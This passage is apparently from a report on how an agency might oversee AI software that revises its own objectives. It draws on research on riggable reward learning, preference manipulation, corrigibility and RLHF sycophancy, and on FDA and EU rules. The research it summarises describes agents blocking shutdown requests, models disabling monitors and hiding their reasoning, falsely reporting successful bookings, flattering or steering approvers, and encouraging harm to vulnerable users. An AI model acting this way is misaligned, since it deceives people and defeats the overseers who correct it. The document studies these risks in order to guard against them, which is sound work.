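If the unit is one revision to the agency's objective, the agency could make 13 revisions between full reviews and have at least an even chance that all of them were sound. Most managers would want better odds, and raising t, the required probability that all the revisions are sound, to 0.9 cuts the number to 2.

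The answer depends heavily on p, which the agency has to estimate. If experts examined 100 past revisions and found 95 of them sound, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With t at 0.5, the limit would be between 5 and 34 revisions.

The formula also applies only if each revision in the stretch has a reliability of at least p, though the revisions need not be independent. If the software makes the obvious improvements first and then turns to more doubtful ones, reliability might start at 95% and fall by one percentage point with each revision. The limit would then be 7 revisions instead of 13.

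A checkpoint's usefulness depends on q, the probability that it detects and corrects an error. Li and colleagues consider 100 units of work with a checkpoint every 13 units. If q is 99%, they calculate that the chance of at least one checkpoint failing is at most 3.8%. If q is 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 99%, which is almost no assurance. Reviewing an objective is different from checking commands, but the comparison shows why an agency should measure q before trusting its reviews.

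A single check at the end of all 100 units has an upper limit of 1%, but this doesn't show that it is better than the schedule with the 3.8% limit, because the two limits cover different events. The 1% covers only errors that remain after the last check, while the 3.8% includes any earlier failure, even one that a later check repaired. The single check also has to find an error anywhere in 100 units with the same 99% reliability, and by then any irreversible harm has already happened.

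The formula's most serious gap for this purpose is that it treats each unit as either right or wrong. If a revision counts as correct whenever it lowers thoroughness by no more than one point, all ten in the opening example are correct. Then p equals 1, and the formula sets no limit on the number of revisions between reviews. The agency therefore needs a second limit, based on the size of the total loss. If it can tolerate a loss of three points and each revision may lower thoroughness by one, it should hold a full review at least every three revisions.

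### When loyalty to the original is the mistake

Strict comparison with the original would also prevent the change the agency most needs, which is to lower the weight on speed from 0.7 to 0.4. If no revision may shift the division of staff time more than one percentage point from the original, the weight can never go below 0.69. If each revision is compared with the current version instead, 30 one-point steps will bring the weight to 0.4, but the rule also allows another 30, to 0.1. Neither rule determines which weight is right. At best, they limit how far the objective moves without a deliberate decision by the manager.

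Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as itself a loss of control. They describe a tourist who finds the road to the airport closed. The tourist can save the holiday by changing the route or even booking a later flight, but will lose it by insisting on the original route. Chin and colleagues also warn that repeatedly resetting goals can turn into gradual goal shift.

Medical AI involves the same choice between stability and adaptation. When Burgon and colleagues trained only the last layer of an X-ray model, the model kept its performance on earlier groups of patients but did steadily worse as a new group replaced them. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found the opposite in models that detect collapsed lungs. Retraining them on data from other hospitals improved results there but worsened them at the original hospitals. An approval rule would reject that update if it considered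 only results at the original hospitals and accept it if it considered only results at the new ones, so somebody has to decide which patients the model should serve.

AI agents can also fail to carry out a change that a person has clearly made. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), agents scored lower when users replaced or withdrew requirements during a conversation, and the drop was much smaller in a control with the same number of turns. The agents often left out a goal that the user had deleted, as they should, but when they had to fill in commands for other software, they commonly put the new value in the wrong field. In the agency, that could mean applying a new weight for complex files to routine ones.

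*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents in a stock-trading simulation would switch from maximising profit to an environmental goal when researchers changed the agents' instructions. A model passed if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 in the last ten steps. Before the instructions changed, the same score would have been a serious failure. The two cases differ in whether someone with authority had changed the goal, so no measurement of behaviour alone can separate them.

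*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. It contrasts a system that reorders its priorities after new intelligence with one that pursues a mistaken reading of its commander's intent, though an outside observer would see only that each had changed its behavior.

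A workable compromise is to let the reference version move, but only after a full review. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a similar approach by China's medical device regulator, which compares the performance of retrained AI with that of the last registered version. Small updates that need no new registration don't move the reference, so their effects accumulate until the difference is large enough to require a review. The agency could apply the one-point margin to the total change since its last full review. If the manager then wanted to go from 0.7 to 0.4, the software would have to present that as one decision, showing the total loss of speed and the original objective's results on the measures that the software can't revise.

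## When a system gains by steering the approver

Objectives can drift even when the software proposing the revisions gains nothing from the drift, but often it does gain. Suppose the agency scores its software by how well the plan does under whichever weight the manager has approved. If a balanced report would lead the manager to approve a weight of 0.4, the software's best score is −0.673. If a report that emphasizes the hardship of waiting would lead the manager to approve 0.8, the best score is −0.500. The office runs no better in the second case, but the objective is easier to score well on. A program that searches for the highest score and can predict the manager's response to each report will pick the slanted report.

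Anchoring and narrow menus can sway a manager without any such gain. Here the scoring itself rewards the software for swaying the manager.

### A child decides whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues study the problem through a child who can't decide whether to value becoming a banker or becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and then adopts that career as a goal. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so a child who adopts it scores 10, while one who adopts medicine scores 1. Whether the child is learning a goal or choosing one depends on what the parents would say:

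| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, each independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

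In the last row, a child who knows the parents well asks the mother and scores 10 instead of 1.

To define these terms, let h be a history, meaning everything the system has done and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process then gives to reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions from the state of the world μ alone, such that

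P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The system's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right in that world.

For the weaker property, take the average of the reward functions that a history might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and call it e(h). The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

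summed over all histories, is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point the system might reach. In other words, nothing the system does can shift the reward function it should expect on average. If some policy can shift it, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can make either career certainly right by choosing which parent to ask. The process is therefore influenceable, because no fixed fact about that world determines the right career.

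A chess example shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up rewarded for a white victory is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

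A riggable process can lead a system to choose an action that is worse under every objective it might be given. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whether the goal is to become a banker or a doctor. Asking her is then the worse choice under both goals, but the child still does it because asking her earns 9 points rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce a guaranteed loss like this one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

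Riggability is fairly easy to test for with the agency's formula because the score is linear in w, so only the average approved weight matters for the definition. The agency could have the software write reports on the same facts in several styles, assign them to managers at random, and compare the average weights the managers approve. A difference between styles would show that the process is riggable, but finding none would not rule out that an untried style could shift the average.

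But the definition does not separate good influence from bad. Suppose the software has data showing that panels are overturning many refusals, and the manager doesn't know this. Telling the manager will predictably lower the weight on speed. The software can therefore rig the process by giving or withholding true information, as well as by slanting a report.

### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the objective to something the system can't affect. In their example, an agent is told to maximise a reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence. If the instruction refers instead to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again.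 The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives it no information about what people would otherwise have written.

More generally, a designer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the learning process would have produced under that policy. For the agency, this might be the weight the manager would have approved after reading a standard report from its auditors.

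The researchers tested the idea on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Every step costs 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each career equal weight until then. The best policies score as follows:

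| Parents' answers | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps walking to the mother and back for an answer it could already predict. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and earns nothing from its career when the mother would have disagreed with him.

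The second row is the most troubling. Both parents would say "doctor", but half the value of the money still counts as long as the agent asks neither of them, so it avoids the question and collects the money. Software that scores well under a vague objective could likewise benefit from never asking the manager to clarify that objective.

The agents in this experiment could learn by trial and error what the parents would say. An agency's software would have to estimate what its manager would have approved in circumstances that never occurred, and nobody could check the estimate directly. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

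That warning applies to approval loops, which exist so that a person can change the objective while the system is running. An agency that wants to keep this power will probably have to accept some riggability, so it should limit what the software can gain by rigging the process.

### When the approver's preferences change

The parents in Armstrong and colleagues' example have fixed answers, but the software may change a manager's view. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decisions over time to cover this. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process keeps the usual states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another, and adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's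 actions can change θ.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this at first, and scores it at −100. Once he has changed, he scores the same action at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system has ten turns, the result depends on which Bob does the judging:

| Preferences used to judge | Influence Bob every time | Do nothing |
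|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Those he has at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

When each step is judged by Bob's preferences at that step, which seems a natural method, the system can offset his early objection with later reward. After two turns, influencing him yields the same total reward as not influencing him, and from the third turn onwards it yields more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the person's new preferences allow a higher long-run average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

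Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. Clickbait raises a reader's satisfaction now and lowers trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it and a far-sighted one will avoid it.

Judging by initial preferences would protect Bob in this example, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would require the system to keep him that way. This standard can also make people unhappy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

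We can't determine from the mathematics alone which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that seems desirable. A teacher who makes a reluctant pupil practise until the pupil loves music could produce the same numbers as the system that misled Bob.

They compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to serve a person whose preferences can change:

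| Notion | How it judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by the preferences held at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Can lock people into their old views |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
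| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not change how preferences develop | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | Only the immediate step | Still permits clickbait and weakens planning |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences treated as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

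All eight either allow undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be useful. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, can be too cautious. Suppose the manager favours the current weight of 0.7 before reading the software's report and would favour 0.4 afterwards. Any change makes the outcome worse according to the manager's earlier view, so ParetoUD leaves the weight at 0.7 even if the report is accurate and the manager would be glad to have read it.

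An ordinary approval loop is closest to judging by final preferences, because the manager decides after reading the proposer's case. Carroll and colleagues say the same of the standard way to train language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers they have already read. Both ignore what the person would have said beforehand. The agency could at least record the manager's view before the report arrives. A large change in that view would not prove manipulation, but it would be a reason to examine how the report caused it.

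Carroll and colleagues use toy examples in which the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. This strengthens their negative conclusion, since real systems would have the same problem without that certainty. Their comparisons with inaction are less useful to an agency, because it keeps deciding files under some weight even if the software does nothing.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026) considered which kinds of influence to permit. In *Constructive Alignment*, they argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, so designers should govern how AI systems affect that process. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, based on good evidence and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation. They also cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences most often when those preferences had been weak or uncertain. A manager with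 no settled view of the right weight may likewise come to prefer 0.6 partly because they approved it.

### A goal that accepts updates

A system can also protect its score by preventing a revision. Software that scores well under a weight of 0.7 may score worse by that original weighting once the manager changes the weight to 0.4. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to remove the gain from resisting such changes. A corrigible goal, in Hudson's sense, gives a system no incentive to avoid changes that people send through designated channels.

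Simple fixes can backfire. Hudson gives the example of a robot in a room with a button that blocks shutdown requests. The robot has to cross a tile where it may receive such a request. If the designer forbids the robot to refuse requests, its best plan is to press the button before crossing the tile. If the designer rewards it for shutting down on request, it may wait on the tile until it receives a request.

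Hudson instead gives the system a free choice to refuse any update, then rewards it for each action as though it had refused. Let a₀ be an action combined with refusing updates and a₁ the same action combined with accepting them. The new reward in state s is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × [i = 1]

Here Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward, under the original goal, that the system predicts if it takes the action and refuses updates. The term in brackets equals 1 if the system accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and δ is a positive bonus. With some invented values for Q and a bonus of 1, the robot's options look like this:

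| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 2 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

Pressing the button wastes time and refusing shutdown carries no penalty, so the robot gains nothing by pressing it. Accepting shutdown then scores the same as refusing, plus the bonus, so the robot does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if the request comes.

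The new goal is also myopic, meaning the system picks each action for its immediate reward and so has no future rewards to protect. It still plans for the long term through the prediction Q. The system receives the reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so it can't increase that reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that it costs nothing in performance up to the first update request. These results rest on several assumptions:

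- The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake.
- The world must respond to a given action in much the same way whichever goal the system has. The proof that performance doesn't suffer relies on this.
- Refusing must be free, and every other way to block an update must cost at least a little.
- The system must predict future rewards well enough for the formula to work.

The free refusal is the most uncomfortable of these in practice, because developers have to give the system a power they hope it will never use. If training only partly instils the new goal, they may have given an unreliable system a veto.

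In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. With the transformation, shutdown followed in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another, so the agents accepted nearly every request. Agents trained in four other ways accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs. One of those groups could not refuse requests but learned to press the button that disabled them, doing so in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs in the two settings.

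In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit could trigger a change of goal. Agents that couldn't refuse the change learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Similarly, if an agency requires its software to accept changes of goal, the software might gain by keeping problems away from the people who could order a change.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost zero. The models still cheated on about 92% of tasks, as the original goal required.

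This result is weaker than it looks because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor", so it shows that the models mostly followed an explicit instruction. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training as the next step.

### Accepting a revision and shaping it

A system can accept every revision and still manipulate what the revision contains. The transformation deals with part of this second problem. The reward is calculated as if the system refuses the update, so the update's content doesn't affect the reward. Scheduling software with a transformed goal would gain nothing by talking the manager into a weight of 0.8.

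But if the original goal is to get proposals approved, a flattering report raises the predicted reward just as it did before the transformation. The software would do its best to influence the manager's decision and then accept it without resistance.

Indifference to an update also doesn't make a system helpful to the person deciding on it. Hudson cites earlier work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, who want a system to keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when one would be beneficial. Under the transformation, whether a system does this depends on its original goal. An agency therefore needs to test acceptance and honesty separately. It can test acceptance by changing the weight and checking whether the software adopts the new one. To test honesty, it has to compare the software's report with the evidence and look for omissions.

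### What models learn from approval

Many language models learn partly from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training leads the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises 2024 research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

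*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can go much further when the feedback is easy to exploit. The researchers trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

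In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

The researchers' countermeasures worked only partly. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even at 75% of the total. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerabilities into them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such weaknesses during training where they exist, but not how common they are.

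Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect of training a shopping assistant to satisfy its users. The shopper wants a product with a certain feature and can see only the price, while the assistant may have information about the feature. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had it:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
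|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it represented as true. These estimates stayed much more accurate than the model's claims, which suggests that training had mainly weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it claimed. A manager who can't check a forecast of overturned decisions is in much the same position as the shopper. However, the experiment used small models in an artificial marketplace, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a larger commercial model would make claims that differ from what it represents as true.

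The effects found with real users are milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a weight of 0.1 for predicted reactions increased real ones by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The models became more cheerful, and they began to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" when the researchers pushed the training too far.

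Users may simply have liked the cheerful chatbot better, and cheerfulness isn't necessarily manipulative. But users seldom reward refusals, so the model that predicted their reactions was biased and sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. A manager's approvals could likewise teach a proposer not to report that a target is out of reach.

### When approval training leads to flattery

Training on approval increases sycophancy only under certain conditions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They count an answer as sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false belief. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one.

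Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and β is 1. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, the rate rises to 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. If agreement scores one point lower, the rate falls to about 14%. A model that almost never agrees at first will barely change at moderate training strength.

Shapira and colleagues then scored agreeing and correcting answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers made agreement more common among the kept answers on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

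Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward when the system agrees with a false belief. In the example with the one-point advantage, a penalty of one point brings the rate back to 30%. The researchers haven't tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both that the system is agreeing and that the belief is false. If a manager thinks speed deserves a weight of 0.7, there may be no fact that makes this wrong, so a proposer could flatter the manager's values without triggering the penalty.

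### From incentive to behaviour

Carroll and colleagues say an objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. A system trained on such an objective may not influence the person this way, because training may never find an optimal policy. Williams and colleagues let their models plan over as many as ten steps, which in theory should reward more elaborate manipulation. They saw no significant increase in harm, because the training was too unstable.

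The behaviour can also occur without a current incentive. A model may have picked up flattery from its training text or an earlier stage of training, and keep using it in a task that doesn't reward it. Attempts at flattery or manipulation may not succeed, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's propensity to use manipulative techniques separately from its success in changing people's beliefs and decisions. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

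The risk that a proposer will steer an agency's manager depends largely on whether past approvals helped to train it. A program that calculates a new weight from appeal results receives no reward when the manager approves it. A language model that writes the accompanying report may still flatter the manager because of its general training, but that training usually relied on raters the model had no information about. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can learn only what works on people in general. A proposer trained on one manager's decisions could learn what works on that manager, for instance that proposals mentioning the backlog nearly always pass.

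The agency can create the same pressure without any training. Suppose 30% of the reports its software drafts are slanted, and slanted reports always have a higher predicted chance of approval than the rest. If the software drafts four reports and submits the one with the highest predicted chance, 76% of the reports that reach the manager will be slanted. Renewing the contract of whichever supplier gets the most proposals approved would also favour slanted reports, but more slowly.

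## Limits set in advance and responsibility for approval

An agency can settle some questions before its software proposes anything. If nobody at the agency has the authority to approve a weight of 0.8, no report can get one approved, however persuasive it is. The agency then has to decide which goals to fix, which to let the software adjust within limits, and which to change only with a person's approval.

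### A stack of five goals

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes sorting an AI agent's goals into five layers. Yang has in mind personal assistants that revise their own instructions, tools and procedures. This is a design proposal, without a working version or a study of users behind it. The last column below applies it to the benefits agency:

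| Layer | Type of goal | Example in the agency |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Safety constitution, which the agent can't change | Every refused claimant receives reasons and can appeal |
| G1 | Founding mission | Decide claims correctly and without undue delay |
| G2 | Owner's goal | Give speed a weight of 0.7 |
| G3 | Improvement objective drawn from experience | Reduce errors caused by missing medical evidence |
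| G4 | Current task | Draw up next week's rota |

A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. For example, the rota can set who checks which files, but it can't remove the reasons from refusal letters to save time.

Under Yang's rules, the agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself if the subgoal stays inside the approved "goal envelope", adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, has a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the people the system is meant to serve, the ceiling on its autonomy, or its effects on the outside world.

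Suppose the software finds that a third of overturned decisions lacked a doctor's letter. It could adopt the goal of halving the number of such cases within three months by having staff look for the letter first. Reading claimants' hospital records directly might work faster, but it would need a new permission and a different privacy policy, so the manager would have to decide.

The first of these goals can shift the balance between speed and care without changing the weight, even though it seems harmless, because looking for letters takes time. If it takes five of every 100 staff hours away from speed, the share of time on speed falls from 70% to 65%, as it would under a weight of 0.65. An envelope therefore has to limit a subgoal's effects as well as its wording, for example by letting no subgoal move more than two staff hours in 100. Reversibility needs similar care, because the agency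 can restore an old rota in a day but can't undo an eviction that followed a wrongful refusal.

Yang also sets conditions for accepting a new version of the agent. It must beat the current version on tests it hasn't seen, reach a minimum safety score, and add no more than a set amount of risk. The agent can't change these thresholds. The limit on added risk is measured from the current version, so small increases can add up, as they did under the Reset policy. The fixed safety minimum eventually stops them, provided other scores can't outweigh it, as they could outweigh the anchor criteria in AMARIS.

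Yang also proposes that the agent predict the effects of each change and that an outside evaluation measure what happened. Large or repeated errors may then reduce the agent's scope for further changes. An agency could easily copy this idea by shrinking the range of weights its software may choose from whenever forecasts of overturned decisions turn out badly wrong.

The top layer, a safety constitution that Yang calls immutable, is the least convincing part. Legislatures change appeal rights, and the people who write a constitution make mistakes. It makes more sense to prevent the software from changing that layer but let people amend it through a slow, public procedure.

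An organisation that runs several agents also has to keep their goals compatible. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this through "framing", which restricts agents' autonomy through their knowledge and goals. In the paper's purchasing example, a supplier's agent may have its own goal, such as serving only one region, but it still has to work within the shared purchasing process. Without framing, a letter-writing program at the benefits agency that is rewarded for short letters could undo the work of a scheduling program that had set aside time for explanations.

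### Change plans for medical devices

American law already allows a regulator to approve some software changes in advance. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs a new authorisation for each significant change. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

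The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

1. A description of the modifications lists specific planned changes. It states whether the manufacturer will make them automatically or by hand, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
2. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update.
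3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It compares the changed device with the device before any changes, and also considers the changes in combination.

The third part guards against small losses adding up. The statute also helps, because another manufacturer that wants to show its device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A plan sets how well each change must perform, as the statistical approval policies described earlier do, but it also restricts what kinds of change a developer may make.

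Under the guidance, a plan generally can't cover a change to the device's intended use. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, which requires the same intended use, and a plan has to preserve that equivalence. The maker of software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, but would need a new submission to have it diagnose pneumonia as well. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

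But an objective can change a great deal while the intended use stays the same. Suppose the X-ray software is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. A retrained version raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers specificity from 90% to 80%, so it finds five more sick patients and raises 90 more false alarms. Both versions flag collapsed lungs, but the second balances missed illness against needless follow-up differently, much as a new value of w would in the agency. A plan can control this by setting minimums for sensitivity and specificity in its test criteria. Whoever approves those minimums should know that they are approving a range of objectives.

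### Oversight and modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates a wider group of systems, and puts most of its duties on those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that, as Li and colleagues note, should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

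- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who can stop the system but has no time to read the reports arguably lacks the necessary support.

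Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each new objective. Changes to objectives matter mainly under the rules on "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it.

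If a supplier had documented and assessed weights from 0.3 to 0.8, an agency could lower the weight from 0.7 to 0.4 without a new assessment. If the supplier had assessed only 0.6 to 0.8, and the lower weight affected compliance, the agency could become legally responsible as the provider, and that responsibility would depend more on the supplier's original range than on the manager's later approval.

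| | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
| Who assesses planned changes | The FDA | Often the provider itself; an outside body for some systems |
| Advance record | Modifications, protocol and impact assessment | Planned changes and the means of keeping the system compliant |
| New purpose | Generally needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment if the first one didn't cover it |

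The second row is the most important difference. A provider that assesses its own plan has an interest in describing the permitted changes broadly.

The high-risk rules might not cover the agency's scheduling software. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Software that only divides staff hours between speed and checking does not decide anyone's eligibility, so it probably falls outside that category. But the weight it gives to each still affects how many people the agency wrongly refuses.

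Some of these duties may not apply yet in December 2026. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 and the rules on substantial modification began to apply to benefits agencies in August 2026 under the original timetable, but do not apply yet under the delayed one. An agency has to check the amended text before relying on either date. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless those systems underwent significant design changes first.

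Other parts of the Act already applied by then, including its bans on certain practices, from February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, from August 2025. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A slanted report to a manager would rarely meet that test.

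### A signature without the means to judge

Suppose the software sends the manager 12 proposed revisions on a Friday, each with a 30-page report, and the director wants them signed within two hours. That leaves ten minutes for each, or 20 seconds a page, and the manager signs all 12.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control that helps to explain what has gone wrong. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. Their second, tracing, is that its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

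One of the 12 revisions might reduce checking on complex files. Many claimants with complex files can't work and will fall into debt if the agency wrongly refuses them, which is a good reason to reject the revision. The manager would have recognised that reason but never had time to find out whom the revision affected, so the manager's signature doesn't make the system any more responsive to what matters.

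Tracing also fails, at least if it stops at the manager, who couldn't explain what the new weight will do. The supplier's engineers understand the formula but can't refuse the revision. The director could extend the deadline but has read none of the reports. The agency has the understanding and authority it needs, but has spread them among people who don't act together.

If claimants then suffer, an inquiry will find the manager's name on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of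 the blame fell on the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions after years of automation.

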